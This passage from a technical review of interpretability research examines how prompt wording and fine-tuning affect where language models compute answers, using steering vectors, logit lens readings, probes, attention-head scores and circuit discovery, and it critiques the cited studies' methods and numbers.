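In Qwen3-4B this was layer 25 on all four question sets. On one of them, CommonsenseQA, taking the top-ranked letter as the answer gave 26% accuracy before that layer and 87% from there on. The other models had their own characteristic layers.

| Model | Usual decision layer | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18 of 32 | 56% |
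| Mistral 7B | 20 of 32 | 63% |
| Qwen3-4B | 25 of 36 | 69% |
| Granite 3.3 2B | 32 of 40 | 80% |

The two exceptions were both on SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, where the layer was 23 in Llama and 33 in Granite. Each test used only 100 questions, and Llama's final accuracy on SuperGPQA was 32%, so its exception may be partly noise.

Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal then fine-tuned Llama and Qwen on 8,000 to 10,000 questions for each set, using LoRA, a method that trains a small addition to the weights. The decision layer stayed the same in seven of eight comparisons. In the eighth, Llama on SuperGPQA, it moved from layer 23 to layer 18, the usual one for Llama. Offering three or five options instead of four, or labelling them with numbers, did not move it in either model. Roman numerals did not move it either, but they made it less distinct. With them, Qwen's accuracy was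 57% at layer 25 and 77% at the end, compared with 70% and 72% with letters.

They attribute this stability to the architecture rather than to training. The evidence supports a narrower conclusion, that each trained model has a preferred layer for this task and light fine-tuning rarely moves it. All four models had already undergone instruction tuning, so earlier training may have fixed the layer, much as DREAM kept the pattern it inherited from Qwen. The preferred layers also range from 56% to 80% of depth, so no single relative depth is common to all transformers.

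The prompts also didn't vary much. The labels and the number of options changed, but the model still had to choose from a list and answer with one token. In a brief test on written solutions to GSM8K problems, Qwen's top token again settled around layer 25, but the pattern was weaker and the other candidate tokens showed no clear trend.

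## Twelve operations in eight prompt templates

The tests of a fixed decision layer changed the answer labels but mostly kept the multiple-choice question. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) varies the wording far more, in the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B v0.3. It covers twelve operations, including antonyms, capitals, past tenses, plurals and translation into Spanish. Each operation has eight templates in four styles, and no two operations share a template. The antonym templates are below, with base Llama's accuracies on a test described in the next part.

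| Style | Template | Accuracy with its own vector |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | The opposite of X is | 0.90 |
| Natural | X has the opposite meaning of | 0.10 |
| Symbolic | antonym(X) = | 0.60 |
| Symbolic | opposite: X → | 0.88 |
| Question | What is the antonym of X? | 0.76 |
| Question | What word means the opposite of X? | 0.86 |
| Formal | Antonym relation: X maps to | 0.88 |
| Formal | Given the word X, the antonym is | 0.92 |

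### Moving a vector from one template to another

Todd and colleagues built function vectors from the outputs of selected attention heads. Nadaf uses a simpler kind, the difference between two averages of the residual stream. To get the antonym vector for "antonym(X) =", the experimenter runs the model on prompts with 15 correct examples, such as "antonym(tall) = short", and on prompts with 15 incorrect ones, such as "antonym(tall) = bread". Both kinds of prompt end with a request that the model has yet to answer. For operation $t$, template $k$ and layer $\ell$, the vector is the difference between the average states at the last token:

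$$v_{t,k,\ell} = \mathbb{E}\big[h^{\text{correct}}_{\ell,\text{last}}\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[h^{\text{incorrect}}_{\ell,\text{last}}\big]$$

Both sets of prompts look like code, so the subtraction should remove most of the format. What remains is whatever only the correct examples supply, chiefly that the second word is the opposite of the first. The experimenter then adds the vector to a prompt without examples, at the layer it came from, with a multiplier $\alpha$ between 0.5 and 5:

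$$h'_{\ell} = h_{\ell} + \alpha\, v_{t,k,\ell}$$

If the new prompt is "The opposite of hot is" and the model writes "cold" within its next five tokens, the vector has transferred from the code template to the sentence, at least for this word. The same vector has to turn "tall" into "short", so it can't just contain the answer. Nadaf checked this by applying the output matrix to the vectors. For the antonym vector in Llama base, the high-scoring tokens included fragments such as "nts", "ible" and "ward". Nadaf concludes that these vectors encode an instruction to compute the answer rather than the answer itself.

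Each of the eight templates supplies a vector for the other seven, which makes 56 ordered pairs per operation, 672 per model and 4,032 in all. The results for Llama base include these:

| Operation | No vector | Vector from the same template | Vector from another template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 0.46 | 0.738 | 0.744 |
| Plural | 0.45 | 0.845 | 0.887 |
| Past tense | 0.50 | 0.893 | 0.793 |
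| Country to capital | 0.08 | 0.665 | 0.632 |
| English to Spanish | 0.56 | 0.833 | 0.656 |

For antonyms, a vector from another template works as well as the template's own. Transfer is weakest for Spanish, where a vector from another template is only modestly better than no vector. Nadaf traces the loss to a few templates that yield poor vectors. Across the six models, a vector's accuracy in its own template correlated at 0.80 to 0.93 with its accuracy elsewhere. Similarity between two templates' vectors predicted almost nothing about transfer once the operation was known.

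Instruction tuning raised accuracy with a template's own vector by an average of 0.21 in Llama, 0.09 in Gemma and 0.07 in Mistral. For antonyms, the gains were 0.13, 0.01 and 0.04, respectively. The templates contain no chat markers, so both versions of a model receive the same wording. Tuning may have made the models better at the operations rather than changed how the vectors act, because the vectors worked best on operations that a model could already do fairly well without them.

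### Style, word order and larger changes of format

Vectors transferred no better between templates of the same style than between templates of different styles. In Llama base, average accuracy was 0.417 within a style and 0.428 across styles ($p = 0.69$), and the difference was not significant in any of the other five models either. A vector taken from code notation apparently works about as well in a plain sentence as a vector taken from another plain sentence.

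This null result is for averages over style, and single templates differ much more. Llama base scored 0.90 on templates like "The opposite of hot is" but 0.10 on those like "hot has the opposite meaning of", though both are natural sentences. The second puts the input before the request, and other operations show a similar drop with this order. Templates that begin with the input had the lowest scores for capitals (0.22), plurals (0.16) and capitalisation (0.00). Finding a word's first letter was an exception, where such a template scored 0.32 and the worst template scored 0.28.

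Word order could well affect where the operation happens. In "hot has the opposite meaning of", the state at "hot" cannot reflect the request that follows, so the model has to find the antonym at a later position. The low scores could also arise because the sentence is an odd way to ask for an antonym, or because a word at the start of a prompt may split into different tokens.

All eight templates also call for a short answer in the model's own words. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, compared more varied formats: open-ended examples in English, open-ended examples in French or Spanish, and multiple choice. They built function vectors from attention heads in Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models. For the same operation, vectors from open-ended prompts were nearly orthogonal to those from multiple-choice prompts. In Llama 3.1 70B, an antonym vector from English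 open-ended examples raised the probability of "sweet" as the opposite of "salty" by 56 percentage points. A vector from multiple-choice examples instead raised the probability of an opening bracket, the start of an answer label, by 53 points.

The format therefore changes what such a vector contains, but may not change where it comes from. Opiełka and colleagues found the same influential heads when they patched activations from one format into the other as when they patched within a format. Each head belongs to one layer, so this suggests that the same layers matter in both formats.

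### The layer that steers and the layer that can be read

Nadaf found that adding the vector in Llama base worked best at layer 11.4 on average over the operations. Averaged over the eight templates, the best layer was 8.0 for plurals and 6.5 for capitals. In the instruction-tuned version, the average over operations was 11.5 and the average for capitals was 5.2. By this measure, instruction tuning hardly changed which layer worked best.

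The logit lens gives much later layers. Nadaf counts an answer as readable from the first layer at which the correct token is among the top ten on at least 10% of prompts. This is layer 24 for plurals in Llama base and layer 30 for capitals in the instruction-tuned version. Across all combinations of operation and model where both layers exist, the median gap is 12 layers and the largest is 26.

The gap is plausible if the vector specifies an operation that later layers must perform, after which the result must still reach a form that the output matrix can use. For plurals, the operation could happen almost anywhere between layers 8 and 24, which is half the network. The last layer at which the vector still works would narrow this range better than the layer at which it works best. If a vector that doesn't contain the answer still produces it when injected at layer 14, some necessary step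 must happen after layer 14.

A different kind of vector reverses the pattern. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* also used prompts such as "The opposite of hot is", but found that steering worked best in the late layers where the logit lens can read the answer. In Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers, the lens read no answers up to layer 15 in any of five families of prompts, and readings rose sharply between layers 18 and 24. Steering at the middle layer had little or no effect. The vectors there come from sorting prompts by their answer:

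$$d_\ell = \mathbb{E}\big[h_\ell \mid \text{answer is "cold"}\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[h_\ell \mid \text{other answers}\big]$$

This vector points towards "cold" rather than towards the operation of taking an opposite. It needs no further computation, only a layer whose states are already close to output form. The best layer for steering the same sentence can therefore be early or late, depending on whether the vector represents the request or the answer. In the notation $\mathcal{L}(\theta, f, p, m)$, the choice of vector is part of the method $m$.

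### Answers that the lens cannot find

The title of *Steerable but Not Decodable* refers to a stronger claim, that vectors can steer a model to answers that can't be read with the logit lens at any layer. The largest gap for a recalled fact is for capitals in Llama base. With the template "country_capital: X →" and a vector at layer 4, the model answered 88% of prompts correctly. Without the vector, the correct token was among the lens's top ten for only 5.6% of prompts at the best layer, layer 32.

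This comparison exaggerates the gap. The 88% comes from the best template, while the lens figure is an average over all eight. Steering accuracy averaged over the same eight was 66.5%. Llama base also gets only 8% of the capitals right without the vector, so there are few correct answers for the lens to detect.

Nadaf also applied the lens after adding the vector, and the reading never rose above 7.8%. Nadaf suggests that the vector works through channels the lens can't detect, for instance by changing where attention heads attend. That cannot fully explain the low readings, because at layer 32, the last in Llama, the lens reading is the model's own output. If the correct capital were the next token 88% of the time, the reading at that layer would have to be at least 88%.

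The scoring rules are a likely explanation. Steering counts as a success if the capital appears anywhere in the next five tokens, whereas the lens score counts only the capital's first token in the next position. A steered model that writes "the city of Paris" would pass the first test and could fail the second. The largest gap has a similar weakness. Llama's instruction-tuned version scored 96% at giving a word's first letter, against a lens reading of 4.7%, but a model could pass a search for one letter in its output just by repeating the word.

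Mistral behaved differently. In its instruction-tuned version, a vector for the colour of objects raised the lens reading from about 1% to 92%. Nadaf proposes that vectors write answers into the residual stream in Mistral but redirect later processing in Llama and Gemma. This may be right, but the same contrast would appear if steered Mistral models tended to start their output with the answer.

The number of undecodable cases is also uncertain, because one table lists 10 of the 72 combinations of operation and model as steerable but undecodable, and another lists 14. Both tables list 68 combinations as steerable, so they must differ in how they classify the lens readings. The count of 68 itself depends on a lenient rule. Llama base counts as steerable for hypernyms, which map a word to its category, because one template reached 0.40, although the average over the eight templates was 0.085,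 below the study's threshold of 0.10.

A better lens might recover some of the missing answers. Nadaf tried a restricted tuned lens, which can rescale and shift each coordinate but can't mix them as the full matrix of Belrose and colleagues can. It recovered the answer in one of the 14 cases. Contrary to Nadaf's argument, failure with such a limited lens is weaker evidence that an answer is absent, not stronger, because a full matrix might still have found it.

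### Probing with a control

For the ten cases in the first count, Nadaf trained a probe with a hidden layer of 1,024 units at every second layer of each model. The test words were absent from the training data. Following Hewitt and Liang, Nadaf also trained a control probe of the same design on randomly shuffled answers. An answer counted as decodable only if the real probe ranked it in the top ten on at least 10% of prompts and beat the control by at least 5 percentage points.

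Five of the ten cases passed. The control mattered most for the colour of objects, where the real probes scored 82–88% in the six models and the controls scored 88–99%. There are so few colour words that ten guesses cover most of them.

Capitals in Llama base passed at layer 2, where the real probe scored 39.6% and the control 12.5%. That layer is near the bottom of the network, before the best layer for steering and 30 layers before the highest lens reading. The pass may not show that the answer is present there, because the probe is poorly suited to operations in which nearly every input has its own answer. The correct token for an unseen country was rarely a correct answer during training, so the probe had few examples to learn it from. Its success may depend on capitals whose names begin with the same token.

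The results for other operations support this doubt. On plurals in Gemma base, the lens reached 80% and the probe 0%. No antonym probe got above 16%, although the lens reached 77% in one model. These probes can't show where a model computes antonyms, because they miss answers that the lens can read without any training.

### Patching between steered runs

Nadaf used activation patching to find where the effect of a vector is concentrated. One run received a vector from the prompt's own template, and another received a vector from a different template. Nadaf then exchanged the residual stream between the runs, one layer at a time, and measured how many correct answers this restored. The experiment covered up to five pairs of templates for each operation.

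| Model | Layers | Best layer for adding the vector (average) | Layers where patching first recovers half the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama base | 32 | 11.4 | 12–18 |
| Llama instruct | 32 | 11.5 | 24–32 |
| Gemma, both versions | 42 | 21.3 | 22–36 |
| Mistral, both versions | 32 | 13.2 | 14–22 |

The last two columns are close for most of the models, and Nadaf reads them as agreeing. They differ widely in Llama instruct, which Nadaf acknowledges. They also disagree for capitals in Llama base, where adding the vector worked best at layer 6.5 on average but patching recovered most answers at layers 12 to 18. A vector that is added early and takes effect several layers later would produce this difference.

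In Llama, instruction tuning also affects the two methods' results differently. The best layer for adding a vector is almost the same in the base and instruction-tuned versions, but the patching range moves about 12 layers deeper. Probing and patching differed in a similar way in Qwen3-0.6B. Lu and colleagues attributed that difference to a delay in using information already present, and the same explanation could apply here.

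However, the patching data are too inconsistent to support strong conclusions. Nadaf gives two conflicting versions of the recovery table. For antonyms in Mistral base, one shows perfect recovery at the best layer and the other shows 7%. For capitals in Llama base, the values are 47% and 87%. Even consistent data would show only where an artificial vector takes effect, which may not be where the model performs the operation unaided.

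### From a best layer to a location

Successful steering at a layer is weak evidence that the model normally performs the operation there. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) points out that many researchers check a proposed location by editing it and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes. Such a change doesn't show that editing elsewhere would have worked less well. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025), the best possible interventions on 16 randomly selected attention heads often made a model as truthful as interventions on the heads where truthfulness was thought to be located.

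A vector added to the residual stream at layer 4 is still there at layer 15 unless something in between cancels it. If a head at layer 15 responds to the antonym request, it can use the vector whether the experimenter added it at layer 4 or layer 12.

The antonym results are good evidence that later parts of Llama respond to the same signal under most of the wordings. But transfer between templates can't show that the response happens at the same depth, since one vector added at layer 8 would work whether the model finds the antonym at layer 15 or layer 20.

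The best layer is also chosen through a large search. For each pairing of a vector with a template, Nadaf tried eight multipliers at every second layer, which makes 128 settings in Llama and about 98,000 steering tests per model. The accuracies come in steps of 0.02, which suggests 50 test words per template. If adding the vector at layer 4 gives 44 correct answers and adding it at layer 12 gives 43, layer 4 counts as the best layer because of a single word. Picking the highest of 128 scores also makes the accuracies somewhat too high.

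A direct test of the prompt effect needs the best layer for each template. The appendices give accuracy for each template but report best layers only as averages over the eight, except for "country_capital: X →" in Llama base, where the best layer is 4. The average of 6.5 for capitals could come from layers 4, 6, 6, 6, 6, 8, 8 and 8, which would mean wording hardly matters, or equally from 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 6, 6 and 20, which would mean one template behaves very differently. The drop from 6.5 to 5.2 after instruction tuning is ambiguous in the same way, and it is smaller than the two-layer spacing of the search.

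The steering tests already contain the missing figures, but interpreting them requires knowing roughly how much the best layer varies when the format stays the same. *Where to Steer* (Gadgil, Lin and Lee, 2026) measured this variation on 13 sets of two-option questions about a model's persona and risky behaviour. The best layer for each question differed from the best single layer for the whole set by an average of 3.8 layers in Llama 2 7B Chat and 6.5 in Qwen1.5 14B Chat. Choosing the best layer separately for every question inflates these numbers, and averaging over 50 words would reduce the variation. Still, a difference of two or three layers between templates would be weak evidence of a format effect unless it also appeared with a second set of words.

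## A task shown by examples and a task stated as an instruction

Nadaf took every vector from prompts that contained worked examples, which researchers call demonstrations. People often give a model an instruction with no examples instead. To get the opposite of "hot", they can write "tall: short, happy: sad, hot:" and leave the model to infer the task, or write "Give the opposite of this word" followed by "hot". The two prompts may share only the word "hot", so a difference in which layers handle the task should be easier to find here than between two phrasings of one sentence.

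Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, compared demonstrations and instructions in base and post-trained models, so their results can show the effects of training as well as of prompts. They adapted the function vectors of Todd and colleagues, which are computed using a score for each attention head.

### Scoring attention heads

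Todd and colleagues start from a prompt whose examples reveal little about the task because the answers are shuffled, such as "tall: sad, happy: short, hot:". For each head $j$, they compute the average output at the last token over intact prompts for task $t$, written $\bar a_j^{\,t}$. They then put this average in place of the head's own output on the shuffled prompt $\tilde p$. The resulting rise in the probability of the right answer $y$ is the head's causal indirect effect:

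$$\text{CIE}_j(\tilde p) = P\big(y \mid \tilde p,\ \text{do}(a_j := \bar a_j^{\,t})\big) - P(y \mid \tilde p)$$

If "cold" has probability 0.05 on the shuffled prompt and 0.08 after the replacement, the head scores 0.03. Each head's final score is its average over prompts and tasks, and the function vector is the sum of the top-scoring heads' average outputs.

GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, has 448 heads, and the vector came from ten of them. Adding it at layer 9 of 28 raised average accuracy on six tasks from 39% to 91% on shuffled prompts, and from 6% to 58% on prompts with no examples. These percentages count only words that the model gets right when given ten correct examples. The ten heads attend mostly to the answers in the examples. An instruction contains no such answers, which is one reason to expect a model to need other heads to follow it.

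### Extending the score to instructions

An instruction has no answers to shuffle, so Davidson and colleagues replaced it with uninformative text of similar length and probability: random-looking tokens, Wikipedia passages or instructions for other tasks. A head scores highly if its average output under the real instruction restores the right answer when one of these texts replaces that instruction.

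The experimenters studied 12 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, from the Llama and OLMo-2 families, on 50 tasks. These included antonyms, capitals and translation, as well as mechanical tasks such as choosing the last word in a list. A larger model, Llama 3.1 405B, wrote the instructions, and the experimenters kept the five that worked best for each task and model. The prompts contained no chat markers. The experimenters built a separate vector for each format $f$ from that format's top 20 heads, $\mathcal{A}^f$.

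### The heads and their depth

The two formats shared 7 of their top 20 heads in both versions of Llama 3.2 3B, and 4 of 20 in both versions of Llama 3.1 8B. Two random sets of 20 would share fewer than one head on average, so the overlap is small but greater than expected by chance.

In the base models, the heads found only with instructions were on average several layers deeper than those found with demonstrations. In the post-trained models, the average depths were almost identical, although the heads still differed. The effect of prompt format on head depth therefore depends on training.

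The depth at which each vector works best follows a similar pattern, though not in every detail:

| Model | Best layer for the demonstration vector | Best layer for the instruction vector |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B base | 13 of 28 | 9 of 28 |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 11 of 28 | 11 of 28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B base | 8 of 32 | 15 of 32 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 14 of 32 | 14 of 32 |

Prompt format has an effect in both base models, but in opposite directions, and has none in either post-trained model. In the 3B base model, the instruction vector works best four layers earlier than the demonstration vector, although the instruction vector's heads are in deeper layers. As in Nadaf's experiments, the layer where a vector works best poorly predicts where the model produces the corresponding signal.

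Davidson and colleagues conclude that post-training adds another way to infer tasks without changing the demonstration heads. Their evidence is that the number of shared heads and the similarity of those heads' outputs between formats stayed the same. However, the best layer for the 8B model's demonstration vector moved from 8 to 14, so post-training may also have affected how that model handles demonstrations.

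These layers relate to the task signal rather than the conversion of "hot" to "cold". The averages also combine all the tasks, so they cannot show whether the layers for the antonym task moved.

### Accuracy with one vector or both

In the best models, the instruction vector raised accuracy on prompts without instructions or examples from below 20% to above 50%. The instructions themselves worked much better. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 8% without any help and 85% with the five best instructions. Davidson and colleagues found that demonstration vectors were more accurate than instruction vectors when each was tested in its own setting (shuffled examples for demonstrations, no examples for instructions). Both did worse in the other's setting, especially instruction vectors.

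Adding both vectors at about a third of the model's depth gave higher accuracy than adding either alone, except in Llama 3.1 8B base, where that depth was far from the best layer for the instruction vector. At least part of the gain comes from the stronger intervention, since adding the same vector twice sometimes worked about as well. The two vectors probably also carry some complementary information, since doubling one matched the combination less often at the best layers or in the other format's setting.

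### Exchanging heads and activations

Davidson and colleagues then built vectors from heads selected under one format and activations recorded under the other:

$$v_t^{f,g} = \sum_{j \in \mathcal{A}^{f}} \bar a_j^{\,t,g}, \qquad f \neq g$$

Vectors that combined heads from one format with activations from the other all did worse than vectors that took both from the same format. If the two formats used the same mechanism, mixing them should have made little difference. The drop in performance was usually smaller with instruction heads and demonstration activations than with the opposite combination, except in base models tested on shuffled examples. Vectors from the least influential heads did no better than adding no vector, so an arbitrary set of heads would not have worked.

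The scores of the heads show the same asymmetry. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the average effects on the probability of the right answer, in percentage points per head, were:

| Heads selected with | Effect on demonstration prompts | Effect on instruction prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 1.47 | 0.19 |
| Instructions | 0.37 | 0.67 |

Instruction heads help more on demonstrations (0.37) than demonstration heads do on instructions (0.19). Davidson and colleagues infer that models follow instructions partly by using heads that play a minor role in learning from examples, and that learning from examples is the more basic ability.

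This asymmetry depends on comparing absolute effects, and the top heads have larger effects on demonstration prompts. On demonstrations, instruction heads achieve 25% of the effect of the heads selected for that format, while demonstration heads achieve 28% on instructions. In the other three models, the demonstration heads are further ahead by this measure, for example 50% against 21% in Llama 3.2 3B base. Davidson and colleagues argue that scale cannot explain their result, because the median head has a larger effect with instructions. But the median head has almost no effect in either format, so it is a poor guide to the scale for the top 20. The asymmetry is therefore weak evidence that one ability is built on the other.

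*Causal Head Gating* (2025) tests whether the formats are separable by switching heads off. Using five tasks, it learns which heads to silence so that a model fails with one format but still succeeds with the other, then tests the result on a sixth task. On plurals, silencing heads to remove instruction-following cut accuracy with instructions from 98% to 0%, but accuracy with examples only from 98% to 92%. Silencing heads to remove the use of examples cut accuracy with examples to 0%, but also cut accuracy with instructions to 21%. The model can evidently use examples without some heads that it needs for instructions, but it is much less clear whether it can follow instructions without the heads it needs for examples.

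### What post-training adds

Instruction vectors from post-trained models also work in some base models. In Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 2 7B and OLMo-2 7B, they raised the base model's accuracy almost to what the same vectors achieve in the post-trained version. These base models could already do the task once given the vector, so post-training seems mainly to have changed how the model produces such a vector from an instruction. In the Llama 3.2 base models, the vectors had little effect or did slight harm.

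OLMo-2 has public checkpoints from several stages of post-training. Instruction vectors became more effective after supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates sample answers, and again after training on preferences between answers. The final stage of reinforcement learning added little. The base model already followed the instructions with 82% accuracy, compared with 84% after supervised fine-tuning. Post-training may therefore have done more to concentrate the task signal in fewer heads, where this method can find it, than to teach the model the tasks.

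How concentrated the signal is among heads also affects the measured overlap between formats. Across the four main Llama models, the top 20 demonstration heads scored, on average, about two to five times as high as the top 20 instruction heads. If a model spreads the instruction signal over many heads with similar scores, small errors can decide which of them make the top 20, so the true overlap might be larger than 4 or 7 heads.

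### Heads that name the task

The two formats have much more in common when heads are selected in a different way. In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) applied the logit lens to the output of each head and selected heads that produced words describing the task. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, head 22 of layer 13 gives "opposite" and "reverse" both for "The antonym of push is" and for a list of antonym pairs. On average over 17 tasks, 73% of these heads were common to instructions and examples.

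Davidson and colleagues found an overlap of only 20% in the same model, but the two results are compatible because they concern largely different heads. The lexical criterion is also lenient, since a head qualifies if one of its top ten words is on a list for the task in at least 10% of prompts. Requiring the same words in both formats favours heads that behave alike in both.

Patching gives stronger evidence of a common signal. Yang and colleagues copied these heads' average outputs into bare prompts such as "Japan:", where the model had to name the capital without being asked. Outputs from instructions and from examples had similar effects, while outputs from a related task, naming the currency, did not. Patching recovered 10% to 90% of performance, depending on the task, so for some tasks most of the signal must travel another way.

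Yang and colleagues attribute much of the difference between prompts to the strength of this signal. Prompts that led to correct answers activated more of the heads, and more strongly. Amplifying the heads' outputs made some failed prompts succeed. A weak signal could also make an operation appear to move to a later layer. If "cold" rises more slowly under one format, it will become the top token in the logit lens at a later layer, even if the same heads are active. The overlap figures come only from post-trained models, so they can't show whether training created the common heads.

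Opiełka and colleagues also looked for heads whose outputs group antonym prompts together across open-ended and multiple-choice questions. These heads lay in similar layers to the function-vector heads, but in each of four models, at most 4 of the top 20 heads were the same. Patching did not identify the format-independent heads as causes of the answer. The causal heads were also less stable across formats than the overall result suggests. When the experimenters patched from open-ended into multiple-choice prompts in Llama 3.1 70B, only one or two of the usual top five heads reappeared, and the effects were tiny.

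### An instruction not to say the answer

Demonstrations and instructions can lead to the same answer through different attention heads. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (Rana, 2026) studied an instruction that should change the answer. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct completed 2,500 prompts such as "The capital of France is", with and without the sentence "Do not use the word 'Paris' anywhere in your answer". When the prompts included the instruction and the model always chose its most probable token, it used the forbidden word on 624 of them.

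Measured with the logit lens, the forbidden word's probability was near zero through layer 21 in every condition (the 28 layers are numbered from 0). The probabilities diverged between conditions in layers 22 to 27. On prompts where the word was very likely without the ban, its final probability under the ban was 0.22 when the model avoided the word and 0.86 when it did not. In the successful cases, the word's probability rose until about layer 25 and then fell.

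The curves match up to layer 21 because the lens cannot yet read the word in either condition, so the match doesn't show that the model performs the same computation in both. Rana also took the state at the answer position from the run without the ban and patched it into the run with the ban. Through layer 17, this changed the word's probability by less than 0.01. But later layers can still read the ban at its own position, so this result doesn't establish a shared path either.

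When the model avoided the banned word, restoring the state from the run without the ban raised the word's probability by at most 0.07 through layer 25, then by 0.24 at layer 26 and 0.38 at layer 27. Layer 27 is the last layer, so patching after it substitutes the other prompt's output, and 0.38 is the full difference between the prompts. Layers 26 and 27 could therefore recreate most of the suppression from a state that did not contain it. This fits Lad and colleagues' account of a late stage in which models remove unlikely candidates.

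When the model produced the banned word anyway, the same patch lowered the word's probability, by up to 0.15 at layer 24. In these cases the ban had, on average, made the word more likely, and this effect reached the answer position several layers earlier than the suppression did in successful cases. So the same sentence can take effect at different depths in the same model, depending on the prompt.

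If the early path were shared, the model would recall "Paris" in the same layers with or without the ban, and the ban would affect only whether it gave that answer. A lens would then show a late difference between the prompts even though the recall had not moved. Demonstrations and instructions, by contrast, seem to take separate paths that come together later. Davidson and colleagues found that the heads common to both formats tended to lie in later layers, where their outputs were also more alike. Rana's experiment cannot confirm a shared path for recall because it patched only the answer position. Swapping the states at "France" would be a more direct test, provided that the ban comes before the question, as it does in Rana's prompts, so that it can influence those states.

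## Circuits traced under different wordings

Davidson and colleagues compared instructions with demonstrations by ranking attention heads one at a time. A circuit describes more of the model because it also includes MLPs and the connections between components. If two wordings of a request produce different circuits, the operation may have moved to other layers, or it may have stayed in the same layers but used other heads. The difference may also be an arbitrary result of the tracing method, if several connections have the same effect and only some were included.

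### How tracing methods choose connections

Automated circuit discovery treats a model as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and MLPs. An edge connects each node to every later node that can receive its output through the residual stream, so even Pythia-410M, with 24 layers, has 80,581 edges. As in activation patching, researchers supply a clean prompt $x$, such as "The book on the table", and a corrupted prompt $\tilde x$, such as "The books on the table". The circuit should contain the edges that make "is" more likely than "are" after the clean prompt, and "are" more likely than "is" after the corrupted one.

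An algorithm called ACDC tests the edges one at a time. It replaces the activation sent along edge $e$ with its value from the corrupted prompt, and removes the edge permanently if the output stays close enough to the full model's:

$$\text{KL}\big(p_{\text{model}}(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p_{C\setminus\{e\}}(\cdot \mid x,\tilde x)\big) < \tau$$

Here $C$ contains the edges that remain, and $\tau$ is a threshold the researchers choose. If two edges carry the same information, ACDC can remove either one but must then keep the other, so small differences between datasets can determine which one stays in the circuit.

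Testing every edge is slow. A faster method, EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients), estimates all the effects at once. Let $M$ be the probability of singular verbs minus that of plural verbs, and let $a_e$ be the activation on edge $e$. The method moves the input from $\tilde x$ to $x$ in $K$ small steps, $x^0, \dots, x^K$, and gives each edge the score

$$I(e) = \big(a_e(x)-a_e(\tilde x)\big)\cdot\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\frac{\partial M(x^k)}{\partial a_e}$$

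Researchers usually average these scores over many prompts and keep the edges with the largest absolute values. They then check the circuit's faithfulness, which is the share of the model's behaviour that survives when every edge outside the circuit carries corrupted activations:

$$\Phi(C) = \frac{M_C(x)-M(\tilde x)}{M(x)-M(\tilde x)}$$

A value of 1 means the circuit reproduces the full effect of changing the prompt. The usual measure of overlap between two circuits is the Jaccard index, the number of edges they share divided by the number found in at least one of them. If two circuits have 100 edges each and share 75, their Jaccard index is 75/125, or 0.6.

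### Circuits that depend on the template

The clearest evidence that wording changes the circuit comes from Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*. They traced a separate circuit in GPT-2 Small for each of 1,000 subject–verb agreement prompts, written in several templates. The templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but shared almost no edges across groups. They also found template-dependent circuits in Pythia-160M and on two other tasks.

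Part of any such difference could be noise, because EAP-IG often finds a different circuit when researchers draw new prompts from the same distribution. Wu and colleagues reduce this problem with a new score. EAP-IG gives the gradient at every step the same weight, whereas their method multiplies each gradient by how much the activation actually changed during that step:

$$I'(e) = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\frac{\partial M(x^k)}{\partial a_e}\cdot\big(a_e(x^{k+1})-a_e(x^k)\big)$$

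On repeated samples of 1,000 prompts, circuits found with this score overlapped at least as much as those from EAP-IG.

Circuits traced from a single prompt are still unreliable. In one example from *Query Circuits* (2025), EAP-IG found no faithful circuit in GPT-2 Small for a prompt, but the small circuits it found for some paraphrases recovered the model's performance on the original prompt. Circuits for two wordings can therefore differ because the tracing method failed on one of them. However, random failures like this can't explain the two groups of agreement templates, because they would also make circuits within a group differ.

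Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, reached a similar result without corrupted prompts. For each head that attends to an earlier token, their method searches for the parts of earlier components' outputs, called signals, that caused the head to attend there. They applied it to indirect object identification, a task with prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", where the model should answer "Mary".

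The circuits for individual prompts formed clusters. In GPT-2 Small, the clusters depended mainly on the order of the names, and in Pythia-160M on smaller wording changes. In Gemma 2 2B, no single feature of the templates accounted for the clusters. The same head could receive different signals in different clusters, corresponding to different ways of finding the right name. When Franco and colleagues gave the task in four languages, the models reused components across languages, but the signals between those components were often specific to one language. A prompt can therefore change what a head responds to without changing the layer involved.

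Training could push a model towards one circuit for all templates. Wu and colleagues tested this with models trained to have few nonzero weights, since earlier research had found smaller circuits in such models. Overlap between circuits for different templates rose as the weights became sparser. But for one of the two coding tasks, overlap between circuits for different tasks rose by a similar amount, which suggests that sparser models may reuse the same components whatever the task. Templates still had distinct circuits in the sparse models.

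### Testing a circuit on another version of the task

Low overlap doesn't prove that two circuits work differently. A more informative test is to run the model with the circuit from one version of a task on prompts from another. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, did this for 32 variants of four tasks in GPT-2 Small, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct. They used EAP-IG and kept the top 5% of edges. For a circuit $C_i$ from variant $i$ and test prompts $D_j$ from variant $j$, the loss from using the wrong circuit is

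$$\Delta_{i\to j} = \Phi(C_j, D_j) - \Phi(C_i, D_j)$$

The transfer fails if this loss exceeds a noise level that they estimated by resampling the test prompts. Of 136 pairs of variants, 43 transferred in both directions:

| Task | Pairs | Both directions | One direction | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | 21 | 3 | 14 | 4 |
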